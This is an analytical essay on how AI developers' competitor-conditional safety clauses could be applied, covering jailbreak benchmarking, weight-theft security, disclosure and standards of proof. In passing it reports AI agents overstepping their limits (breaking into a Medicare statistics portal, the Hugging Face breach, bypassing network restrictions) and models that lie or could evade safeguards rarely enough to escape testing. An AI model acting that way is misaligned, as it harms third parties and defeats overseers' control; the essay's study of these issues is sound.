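Small differences between developers' safeguards are hard to establish because measured attack success rates depend heavily on how testers count successes. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight attacks on three open-weight models. One type of attack had an average success rate of 96.0% when they counted successes by matching keywords and 2.7% when they used another language model to judge the answers. Two of the attacks swapped places in the ranking when the researchers changed the number and arrangement of attempts. In a separate experiment,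 they sent each request 100 times without changing it, and half of the requests succeeded even by the stricter judging method. A test that takes one answer per request can therefore badly underestimate how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

Another difficulty is deciding whether to compare how far a system's safety drops under attack or how unsafe it is once attacked. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, ran 264 prompts on eight open-weight systems, first plainly and then as jailbreaks. The average share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a difference of 7.57 percentage points that they call the resilience gap. This gap would be no use by itself for judging whether OpenAI's trigger has been met. A system that went from 1% to 9% unsafe answers would have a gap of 8 points, while one that gave 30% in both cases would have no gap, though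 it would be much more useful to an attacker.

Three of the eight systems gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. They may be robust, but Maple and colleagues also suggest that the systems may have failed to understand the altered prompts or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. The researchers also found that AI judges tended to mark safe answers as unsafe.

These studies are good enough to show a gap like the one between Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They couldn't settle a dispute over a few percentage points. (The British and American government institutes test safeguards too, sometimes with access that academic testers lack.)

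### Harm by the model itself

OpenAI lists five possible claims about the risk of harm from a misaligned model. The first three are that the model can't carry out harmful tasks on its own, that it reliably applies human values, and that it reliably follows instructions that rule out the harm. If none of these holds, human and AI overseers may still catch harmful actions in time, or the system's design may deny the model the access it would need.

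An outsider can test the first three to some extent by giving a released model long tasks and watching what it does. But behaviour in tests is weak evidence. The critique of OpenAI's framework points out that a model trying to evade its safeguards could take catastrophic actions so rarely that none occurred during testing. If a model does something disastrous once in a million tasks on average, a test of 10,000 tasks would find nothing 99% of the time, but ten million tasks of ordinary use would lead to about ten disasters.

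OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that it trains frontier models without live internet access, isolates them in virtual machines, and monitors every internal use that involves tools. Oversight and system design are internal, so competitors can't check this account, and OpenAI can't check similar claims by a rival. Monitoring also costs money. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A rival could save that money by not monitoring, and its customers would probably never notice.

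An unreleased system has no customers to misuse it, so its main safeguards are internal oversight and weight security. Outsiders may learn of a weakness in either only after harm has occurred, as with the Hugging Face breach in July.

### Theft of the weights

RAND, an American research organisation, published the usual standard for judging how secure a model's weights are in a 2024 report based partly on interviews with 32 experts. Someone who steals the weights can use the model without restrictions or monitoring, and needs little more than the computing power to run it. RAND estimated that this computing power cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens at the time.

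*Securing AI Model Weights*, the security firm Irregular's summary of a report its chief executive co-wrote, lists 38 distinct ways to attack a developer to get its weights and describes five security levels. *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes Level 1 as enough to stop amateurs and Level 3 as enough to stop criminal syndicates or insiders. A developer at Level 5 could plausibly withstand top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber powers, according to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

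Comparing developers would be simple if their levels were known. A rival at Level 2 would lack security comparable to that of a company at Level 3. But nobody states these levels publicly, so the speaker in *Security* can only estimate where the companies stand. RAND explains that developers can't responsibly share all the details of their defences.

OpenAI's own commitment doesn't correspond to the levels either. For High models, OpenAI promises practices such as strict access limits, multi-factor authentication and regular outside audits. Two companies could adopt every practice on OpenAI's list and still differ by a level or more. The critique argues that nobody can judge a company's security level from principles like these, and that companies should instead provide the results of attempted break-ins and state which attackers they expect to withstand.

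The absence of known thefts is also weak evidence that a competitor's security is adequate. A thief can copy the weights without removing the original, so even the owner may not notice. A publicly known theft is good evidence that the security was inadequate against that attacker, but by then the attacker already has the weights.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a rival has excellent filters but poor weight security. Its system is as safe as OpenAI's against an amateur with a customer account, but its filters won't stop a criminal group that can steal the weights and run the model without the filters. The safeguards are therefore not comparable. Yet OpenAI would gain nothing by loosening its own refusals, since amateurs have no new source of help until someone steals the rival's weights and passes them on. Section 4.3 limits any adjustment to the same capability area but not to the same kind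 of safeguard, so only the condition on overall risk would stop OpenAI from weakening its filters in response to the rival's poor security.

Another rival might offer a dangerous model that refuses nothing, but only to vetted users. OpenAI accepts trust-based access as a way to prevent misuse, so a tester who saw no refusals would be wrong to report that the model had no safeguards. How well this access control protects depends on the vetting and the number of users. Suppose each vetted organisation has a 0.1% chance per year of a malicious insider or a hijacked account. The chance of at least one case in a year is 18% with 200 organisations and over 99% with 5,000. The same vetting could therefore be comparable to strong refusals in a small pilot but not in a wide release.

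The judgement is easiest when a model's weights are open, because anyone who downloads the model can train away its refusals, and the developer can't monitor or ban people who run it on their own machines. RAND adds that securing particular copies no longer has any value. Scores on jailbreak tests can badly mislead for these models. In *aiXamine*, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5 models scored 98 to 99, above every model that the study tested through a company's servers, including Claude-4.5. Those scores show how the models behave as published, but an attacker can modify them.

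Removing dangerous knowledge from a model is one safeguard on OpenAI's list that could still work after the model is downloaded. But OpenAI's tests of open-weight models include further training, and a model that still lacked the knowledge after that training would not cross the threshold. So an open-weight model that does cross it will almost always lack comparable safeguards against misuse.

### When a gap raises the risk

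A gap in safeguards matters to the baseline risk only if attackers can use it. In a hypothetical year with invented success rates, 100 would-be attackers have access only to OpenAI's model, and 1% succeed, so there is one successful attack. Then a rival with weaker safeguards releases an equally capable system. Sixty of the attackers can access it, and 10% of those succeed. The other 40 still have only OpenAI's model.

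- If OpenAI keeps its safeguards, the expected total is 60 × 10% + 40 × 1% = 6.4 attacks.
- If OpenAI relaxes them and its own rate rises to 5%, the total is 60 × 10% + 40 × 5% = 8.0.

The rival's system raises the baseline from 1.0 to 6.4 attacks, but relaxing safeguards would still add 1.6. It would add none only if all 100 attackers could access the rival's system.

| Attackers who can reach the rival | OpenAI keeps its safeguards | OpenAI relaxes | Attacks added |
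|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| 60 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 1.6 |
| 90 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 |

Suppose there are *N* attackers, a share *s* can get the rival's system, and relaxing OpenAI's safeguards raises the success rate of attackers using its system from *q* to *q′*. Relaxing them then adds *N*(1 − *s*)(*q′* − *q*) attacks, as long as the rival's system remains the better choice for those who can get it. This number doesn't depend on the success rate with the rival's system. If 40% of attackers succeeded with that system instead of 10%, relaxing OpenAI's safeguards would still add 1.6 attacks, but this would be an increase of 7% on 24.4 attacks instead of 25% on 6.4. A company that measured the increase as a percentage would therefore find OpenAI's condition on overall risk easier to meet when the rival's system is more dangerous, although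 the number of extra victims might be the same.

The share of attackers who can reach the rival therefore deserves at least as much attention as its safeguards. Timm and colleagues warn that terrorists refused by one model could look for another. Some surely could, but others may not know which model has the weakest safeguards, or may lack access to it because of where they live or because the rival vets its users. A state with its own hackers might be able to steal the rival's weights when a lone extremist can't. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls for evaluators to specify more precisely which attackers they have in mind, to make comparisons between systems more meaningful. That precision matters here because relaxing one's own safeguards might add almost nothing to the risk from states but a good deal to the risk from lone extremists.

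How long the gap lasts also matters, because a rival may repair or withdraw a closed system within weeks. Suppose the rival in the example withdraws its system after four weeks, and attacks are spread evenly over the year. The year's total would be about 1.4 attacks if OpenAI kept its safeguards throughout, and about 5.2 if it relaxed them at once and never restored them. In the second case, most of the damage would come after the rival's withdrawal had removed the reason for relaxing safeguards. By contrast, a developer can't recall copies of an open-weight model after releasing it.

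### What staying "more protective" requires

In the example, OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival requires it to keep attackers' success rate with its model below 10%. The promise has some value, since at 12% even the 60 attackers with access to the rival would do better with OpenAI's model, and the total would rise to 12 attacks. But OpenAI could relax its safeguards to 9% without breaking the promise, and the total would still rise from 6.4 attacks to 9.6. OpenAI needs the separate condition on overall risk to rule this out.

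To keep the promise, OpenAI would have to keep measuring the rival's safeguards for as long as its own stayed relaxed. Suppose it sends 500 test requests to each model and gets 50 dangerous answers from the rival's and 25 from its own. The true rates would then probably lie between 8% and 13% for the rival and between 3% and 7% for OpenAI, so the rival's rate is clearly higher. If the rival then halved its rate, the two would be about equal, and OpenAI would find out only by testing again.

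Each new version of OpenAI's or a competitor's model needs a new test, because OpenAI cannot assume that a newer version will resist jailbreaks better. Timm and colleagues found that ten expert-guided universal jailbreaks worked on Grok 4.3 in biology and none worked on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better, or did worse, in the other four domains. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests and counted a jailbreak only if at least four of five AI judges confirmed it. Resistance did not consistently rise or fall with the models' age, although the newest model's result is harder to compare because it faced a different attacking model.

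The two companies' models would also have to face the same attacks, with the same number of attempts and the same judges. Otherwise OpenAI could choose, perhaps unintentionally, the test on which its own model did better. Outsiders have no such test they can run for weight security. OpenAI could be confident of keeping its weight security ahead of the rival's only by not relaxing it, or by keeping it so high that the rival was very unlikely to match it.

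The critic does not trust OpenAI to stay ahead of the rival, but still thinks it is better that OpenAI has publicly promised to do so and to share information to validate the claim.

Sharing detailed proof that a rival's safeguards are weak could help attackers. Maple and colleagues handle a similar problem by publishing rates but sharing the attack prompts only with authorised auditors and trusted researchers. Timm and colleagues sent the full transcripts privately to the companies whose models had failed, and OpenAI could do the same with a rival. If the rival then fixed the weakness, the baseline risk would fall and OpenAI would lose its reason to relax its own safeguards.

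## What developers reveal about their systems and what stays hidden

A developer knows how its model scored on every test of dangerous abilities, which attacks got past its filters, and who can reach the weights. A competitor judging that model has only what the developer publishes, what leaks, and what outsiders can measure. OpenAI's review of other companies' safeguards relies on "any public evidence", so its findings depend on what those companies make public. Anthropic has the same problem when it compares itself with competitors in its Risk Reports.

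OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for a major release, the scope of its tests, and the capability results in each of its three fields. If a model is past the High threshold, OpenAI also promises to publish information about the safeguards. But it may redact or summarise any of this to protect intellectual property or safety, so a competitor might learn that OpenAI has a filter and considers it good enough without getting the figures needed for a comparison.

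### What companies publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed count of what developers disclose. It checked 13 companies against 100 items of information about their flagship models and business practices. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The average had been 58 a year earlier, but some of the fall may come from a harder test, since 55 of the 100 items were new and only nine were unchanged.

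Most of the items, such as energy use or the sources of training data, have no bearing on a competitor-conditional clause. These do:

| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests, at release | 12 |
| Measures against theft of the weights | 8 |
| Risk thresholds | 7 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Results of tests of its safeguards | 3 |
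| Enough detail for outsiders to repeat the safeguard tests | 0 |

The companies published least about how well their safeguards work, which is what OpenAI most needs to know to apply its clause. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI gave any results. Eight companies described their protection against theft, but they only had to say what measures they used, which doesn't show how strong those measures are. The figures cover models from early to mid 2025, such as Grok 3 and OpenAI's o3, so they are better evidence of the companies' disclosure habits than of what is known about their current systems.

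The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent, with evidence up to June 3, 2026. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, two of which appear here beside the overall grade:

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ |
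| Z.ai | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | D- |

Anthropic's B+ for information sharing covers matters such as publishing the model's standing instructions, signing voluntary commitments and taking positions on regulation, so it doesn't mean that a rival can see how good Anthropic's safeguards are. The grade for risk assessment is more relevant because it covers tests for dangerous abilities and how far outsiders took part in them.

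The Future of Life Institute admits it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice. It cannot assess how well companies protect their weights, because the companies rarely publish that information, and it has to assume that their official reports are true. It sent all nine companies a survey to fill the gaps, but four, including xAI, did not return it.

A clause about rivals that lack comparable safeguards is most likely to apply to the companies with the lowest grades. The lack of documentation matters less for DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, because they have published the weights of leading models, which anyone can test. xAI is harder to judge because it discloses little and sells access to its flagship model without releasing the weights, so a competitor can't read much about its safeguards or examine the model closely.

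### Late and missing safety reports

The main public source on a single model is usually its system card, or model card, which describes the model's abilities, its safeguards and the tests the developer ran. Companies normally publish the card on release day, but not always. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, apparently breaking promises to the US government and at international summits.

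Sometimes a company publishes a system card for one version of a model but not for another version it sells. On March 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro, but only Thinking had a system card. According to the LessWrong post *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Pro was probably the best model in the world for many dangerous tasks, including biological research and cyberattacks. According to a later correction to the post, the practice goes back at least to o3-pro in 2025. OpenAI may have tested Pro privately or decided that the results for Thinking covered it, and a competitor had no way of knowing which.

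In February 2026 Google upgraded Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked Google whether it had published new risk tests. Google answered that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, whose tests still applied, and later added that it had run further tests. A week afterwards it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, the test results available that week were for a different model from the one Deep Think was using.

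Even a card published on time may not settle whether a company has the safeguards it promised. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had treated as High in cybersecurity, without the protections against misalignment that its framework seemed to require. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that those protections were necessary only if the model could also operate independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that it could not, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". A rival with a clause like OpenAI's could have used the same documents to argue that OpenAI lacked the safeguards.

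xAI provides a case in which a company's own figures counted against it. In August 2025, six months after its deadline, it published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK benchmark. A week later, Gallagher writes, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI said that the limit did not apply to a coding model. Dishonesty isn't one of OpenAI's three fields, but a rival that published a comparable figure for biology would make OpenAI's task much easier.

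### What the law makes public

Since January 2026, California has required some of these disclosures by law. The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, this applies to companies that use extremely large amounts of computing power and have annual revenues above $500 million. They must also publish a transparency report for each model they release. They may redact trade secrets and details that could endanger security, but must explain the redactions as far as they can.

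Other information goes only to officials. The National Law Review notes that a developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to notify California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. California's act exempts both kinds of report from public records requests. From 2027 the office will publish anonymized yearly summaries of incidents.

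New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. In Europe, companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI give the European Commission's AI Office a full safety framework and a report on each covered model. They publish only summaries of these documents, and only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

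| Rules | What a competitor can read | What goes to officials |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework; a transparency report on each released model | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Safety framework | Incident reports |
| EU Code of Practice | Summaries, where necessary | Full framework; full model reports; serious incident reports |

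OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's complete published framework for California, but for Europe it is only the public summary of a fuller document. It describes how the company secures its model weights only in general terms, mentioning measures such as encryption and a rule that several people must approve access.

Companies also have some choice over what they publish to comply. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic issued a separate compliance document. Gallagher calls it much thinner than the company's voluntary policy, because it defines levels of risk without tying them to binding protections. A competitor may therefore learn less from the document with legal force than from the voluntary policy.

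SB 53 makes published claims more believable because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Gallagher doubts that the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation will deter companies worth hundreds of billions.

### Models that outsiders cannot use

SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer releases a model. Before that, competitors depend on what the company chooses to announce and on what the model visibly does. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced by a model it had not released, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, so rivals could verify them without trusting OpenAI. The manuscripts were strong evidence that the model existed and was very good at mathematics, but they did not show whether it could help someone make a weapon or how OpenAI protected it.

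Press reports sometimes reveal more. In September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. A competitor could learn from this that the system existed and had a weakness, but could not examine the system or learn what controls surrounded it. Government institutes can test some models before release, though they don't necessarily publish all their findings.

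Some released models are nearly as hard to examine. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes a model that OpenAI gave only to a small group of vetted customers in November. According to OpenAI, its researchers used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla, its maker, classed as high severity. OpenAI also reports that they developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Mozilla has begun releasing fixes, so part of this evidence doesn't rest on OpenAI's word alone. The evidence reveals a lot about the model's capability, but it doesn't show how well OpenAI vets customers, which is the main safeguard.

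### How late the news arrives

Accidents can reveal what an unreleased system can do and where its safeguards fail, but the news may arrive months later. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching spending on medicines as part of a test broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The 84 days in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* run from June 18, the American date of the break-in, to September 10, the Australian date of the email. In Australian time, the break-in took place on June 19, so the delay was 83 days.

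According to documents released to the Australian parliament and reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by August 12, after a review covering billions of agent runs. For up to 54 days, therefore, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. It then took at least another 29 days to tell the Australians, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

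The email went to a mailbox for tips from the public, where staff noticed it about 36 hours later. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The public heard only after that, so any competitor without inside information waited more than 90 days. Tom's Hardware notes that on September 16 OpenAI had published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, along with six incident reports that did not appear to include this one. Under that framework, cases that affect third parties go on a "Slow Track" for security reasons, although OpenAI intends to publish a first notice as soon as possible.

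Confirmation of a Gemini model's intrusions in May took longer. It came around September 19, 111 to 141 days later, depending on the day in May. The Hugging Face breach became public much faster because Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on July 16, three days after the July 11 to 13 attack ended. According to its own technical report, OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible.

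These delays matter because models change quickly. By the time the public heard about the Medicare break-in, OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra. A rival that used the incident to judge OpenAI's safeguards would have been judging the ones in place in June, which OpenAI might since have fixed or let get worse.

Asking OpenAI directly would not have helped at first either. If a rival had asked in July whether any OpenAI agent had broken into a government website, OpenAI could have honestly answered that it knew of none.

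Ordinary test results can come out much sooner than news of accidents. OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating on September 1, two days before it began the release.

### Why companies keep things back

Some secrecy protects the business, because a detailed account of how a company trains its model or runs its monitoring would help competitors copy its methods. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies may also see their computing infrastructure as an advantage worth hiding, and that copyright lawsuits discourage them from describing their training data. Reporting a model's risks can invite lawsuits from customers the model later harms. Good results on capability tests, by contrast, help sell the product, which probably explains much of the gap between the 12 companies that published capability results and the four that published risk tests.

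Security is a better reason to withhold information about some safeguards than about others. Describing a filter's blind spots exactly would help attackers, while explaining in general terms how a company protects its weights probably would not. Wan and colleagues think companies could meet their standard on weight theft with little or no loss of security. Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information, both met it.

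The clauses give competitors another reason to keep quiet. If a rival admitted that its safeguards were weak, OpenAI might respond by relaxing its own and offering customers a less restricted product. A rival that announced it would soon have a highly capable model could release Anthropic from its duty to delay.

### When silence is bad news

Two economists, Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), worked out when an audience should take silence as a bad sign. Suppose ten companies have safeguards that score 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, and each can publish its score or withhold it but cannot lie. If all ten are silent, outsiders will assume each scores the average, 55.

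The five companies with scores of 60 or more then gain by publishing. That leaves five silent companies with an average score of 30, so those at 40 and 50 publish too. The average of the remaining three is 20, so the company at 30 publishes, and then the one at 20. Only the worst company gains nothing by publishing, and observers can identify it because it is the only one still silent.

For this to work, publishing has to be free, and outsiders must know that the company has the information and be able to trust what it publishes. Everyone also has to agree on what counts as good news. AI safeguards meet these conditions poorly.

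*Discretionary Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 1983) examines the cost of publishing. If legal risk or help to attackers makes publishing as bad for each of the ten companies as losing 20 points, only those with scores above 75 gain by publishing at first. As the average of the silent companies falls, those at 70 and 60 also publish. The five companies from 10 to 50 stay silent, with an average of 30. The company at 50 would gain nothing from publishing, since its score minus 20 points is also 30. An outsider who took silence to mean a score of 10 would be wrong about four of the five.

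Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) deals with the case where outsiders don't know whether a company has anything to disclose. They can't tell a developer that never tested its filters from one that tested them and withheld a bad result. The Future of Life Institute found that outsiders often can't check the results companies do publish, either. Companies may also disagree about which results are good news, because a high score for finding software flaws attracts security customers but can also bring the model under stricter rules.

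A company that publishes nothing about its safeguards may still have some. Wan and colleagues cite an earlier study of 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration they would protect their model weights. By the end of 2024, 11 had published nothing about how they did so. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their measures, partly because the researchers had asked. The two groups differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but presumably at least some of the companies that answered had protected their weights before anyone asked.

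A company's silence about its safeguards can be evidence that they are inadequate. Suppose half of all rivals have adequate safeguards, and that 60% of those publish evidence of them, compared with 20% of the rest. Then 40% of the companies with adequate safeguards and 80% of the others are silent, so a silent company has a two-in-three chance of having inadequate safeguards. That would be a good reason to investigate the company, but it wouldn't prove that its safeguards are inadequate.

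### What rivals can tell each other

Companies could also exchange information privately. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta later joined. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. But Wan and colleagues list only five of the 13 companies in the transparency index as members, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral are not among them.

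Such an exchange is better for fixing weaknesses than for proving they exist. A company can warn the others about a new jailbreak without saying how often it works on its own model. If the company did share that figure in confidence, OpenAI could hardly cite it publicly to show that OpenAI's safeguards were still stronger, as section 4.3 requires.

Competition law limits what rivals can discuss. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty forbid agreements that restrain competition, and exchanging sensitive business information can break either rule. American courts usually weigh the effects of an exchange rather than treating it as automatically illegal. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Warnings about jailbreaks look much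 like cyber threat information.

An unreleased model's abilities and launch date are more sensitive because they reveal a company's product plans. An agreement between companies to delay releases would be riskier still, even if the motive was safety, because customers would lose the benefit of competition during the delay.

Rivals could reduce the legal risk by giving the details to an independent body that passed on only a conclusion, such as whether a system had crossed a threshold. No such arrangement exists yet for OpenAI's clause. The nearest is a pilot that OpenAI announced on November 16, 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. But the pilot covers only OpenAI, and rivals will learn only what the four organizations publish under its rules.

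## How much proof is needed, and what happens when a developer acts on rumour

OpenAI has to "rigorously confirm" the facts about a rival before it relaxes its safeguards. Anthropic needs "clear evidence" that no competitor is close before it has a duty to delay, and "strong evidence" about competitors' protections before it has a duty to match them. Neither company defines these phrases or attaches a probability to them, and Anthropic doesn't explain whether clear evidence is more or less than strong evidence. (American courts have a standard called "clear and convincing evidence", between the balance of probabilities and proof beyond reasonable doubt, but Anthropic doesn't refer to it.)

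For its own models, OpenAI requires less evidence to increase protection than to reduce it. It starts work on safeguards once a model "appears likely" to cross a capability threshold, before any formal finding, and reviews existing safeguards if it finds "reasonable evidence" that they are failing. It requires rigorous confirmation before relaxing safeguards because of a rival, which makes sense if too little protection is a worse mistake than too much. By contrast, the appendix to Anthropic's policy sets a high standard of evidence for taking on extra duties.

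One way to give "rigorously confirm" a definite meaning would be to require a safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) describes safety cases as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk" like those other safety-critical industries use. A case about a rival could set out each claim in the trigger, the evidence for it and the best reasons to doubt it. But OpenAI treats safety cases as an aspiration even for its own training runs, and doubts that AI developers can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. It would have much less evidence about a rival's system. Even with full access to Astra, OpenAI took two weeks after announcing that the model might be Critical in cybersecurity to conclude that it was.

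### Who benefits when the facts are unclear

When evidence about a competitor's system is missing, OpenAI's clause keeps its safeguards in place, but Anthropic's does not require it to delay.

The two companies' policies also create opposite incentives to investigate rivals. OpenAI could gain a permission by learning more about them, while Anthropic could only take on a duty by finding out that it leads. This doesn't show that Anthropic avoids looking, and it needs information about competitors for other purposes.

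Anthropic expects that it often "will not have enough information", but it also writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases outside the appendix. It added the statement about pausing in version 3.1, five weeks after the new policy took effect, and described that version's changes as mostly clarifications. The statement lets Anthropic act on weaker evidence. But it commits Anthropic only to considering a pause, so outsiders would have little basis for saying it broke its word if it decided against one.

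Clear evidence of a lead will probably be rare. Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated research twice since February 2026, in versions 3.1 and 3.4, and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". If the company finds it hard to define when its own models cross the threshold, it will find it harder to show that no other developer's models will cross it soon.

Once a duty to delay has begun, though, mild doubt may not end it, because the duty lasts until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If "clear evidence" means 90% confidence and "believe" means more than 50%, a rumour that cut Anthropic's confidence from 92% to 70% would prevent the duty from arising but wouldn't end a delay already under way. Anthropic has defined neither term, so it could just as well read both differently.

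### How small doubts add up

OpenAI's trigger requires that the rival's system exists, crosses the threshold, lacks comparable safeguards and has raised the baseline risk. Suppose OpenAI is 90% confident that each condition is met, given that the earlier ones are. The chance that all four are met is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, which leaves about a one-in-three chance that at least one is not.

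| Confidence in each answer | Chance that the first three are right | Chance that all four are right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 41% |
| 90% | 73% | 66% |
| 95% | 86% | 81% |
| 97.4% | 92% | 90% |
| 99% | 97% | 96% |

The middle column applies on a strict reading of section 4.3, under which OpenAI doesn't have to confirm that the baseline risk has risen.

The percentages have to be conditional because the same evidence often bears on several answers, and multiplying four unconditional figures would count the same doubt more than once. For example, if a rival sells a model and publishes good test results for it, OpenAI hardly needs separate proof that the model exists.

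One uncertain answer can weaken the whole case. If OpenAI is 99% sure of three answers but only 60% sure that the safeguards are inadequate, multiplying these probabilities gives 58% confidence in the whole case. Certainty about the other three would raise that only to 60%, so OpenAI should focus on investigating the safeguards.

Anthropic's lead scenario has a similar problem because it covers every competitor. If Anthropic had six serious competitors and gave each an independent 10% chance of soon having a highly capable model, it would be only 53% confident that none of them would. To be 90% confident of that, it would need to put each competitor's chance at about 1.7%.

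### How sure a developer should be before relaxing

The right standard depends on the cost of each mistake. A developer can relax its safeguards when the trigger is false, or keep them when relaxing would have been justified. Let *p* be the probability that the trigger is true, *L* the cost of relaxing wrongly, and *K* the cost of keeping the safeguards needlessly. Relaxing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L*, and keeping the safeguards has an expected cost of *pK*. Relaxing is therefore the better choice only if

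*p* > *L* / (*L* + *K*).

If wrongly relaxing safeguards is nine times as bad as keeping them when relaxing is justified, the developer should relax them only if it is more than 90% sure that relaxing is justified. At 66%, the expected harm from relaxing is 0.34 × 9, or about 3.1, compared with 0.66 from keeping the safeguards, so relaxing is nearly five times as bad. The threshold would be 50% if the two mistakes were equally bad, and 99% if wrongly relaxing were 99 times as bad.

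(Even a true trigger doesn't mean that relaxing is harmless. OpenAI must separately judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, so *p* should really be the probability that both conditions hold.)

The same formula applies to Anthropic's duty to delay, and it shows that requiring strong proof is cautious only when the proof is needed before taking the riskier action. If "clear evidence" means 90% confidence, Anthropic must delay only when it is at least 90% sure that it leads. That standard would minimise expected harm if delaying by mistake were nine times as bad as proceeding by mistake. If proceeding by mistake were nine times as bad, Anthropic should delay whenever the chance that it leads is above 10%.

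### Who pays for each mistake

If a developer wrongly relaxed its safeguards, the public would suffer most of the harm. Most victims of a catastrophe would have no connection with the company, and no company could fully compensate them.

Much of the burden of keeping safeguards falls on the developer. OpenAI, for example, uses computing power for monitoring and loses time to pauses. The Chinese news site IT之家 (2026) reports that after a model in training bypassed its network restrictions on September 20, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI acknowledges that its newer safety requirements slow its releases. Safeguards also burden customers when a filter refuses legitimate work.

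In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes the claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the company has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. thezvi accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company, but adds that at other times it doesn't.

A company and the public can need different levels of proof because they bear different losses. Suppose wrongly relaxing safeguards adds a 0.3% chance of a $300 billion disaster, an expected loss of $900 million. The company expects to bear $50 million of that loss through lawsuits and lost business. Keeping safeguards that aren't needed costs the company $100 million and costs nobody else anything.

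- Counting everyone's losses, relaxing wrongly is nine times as costly, so the company should be more than 90% sure.
- Counting only the company's losses, it is half as costly, so anything above 33% is enough.

At 66%, the company would profit on average from relaxing, although the public would lose heavily. If the standard of proof is undefined, the company can choose between these two figures.

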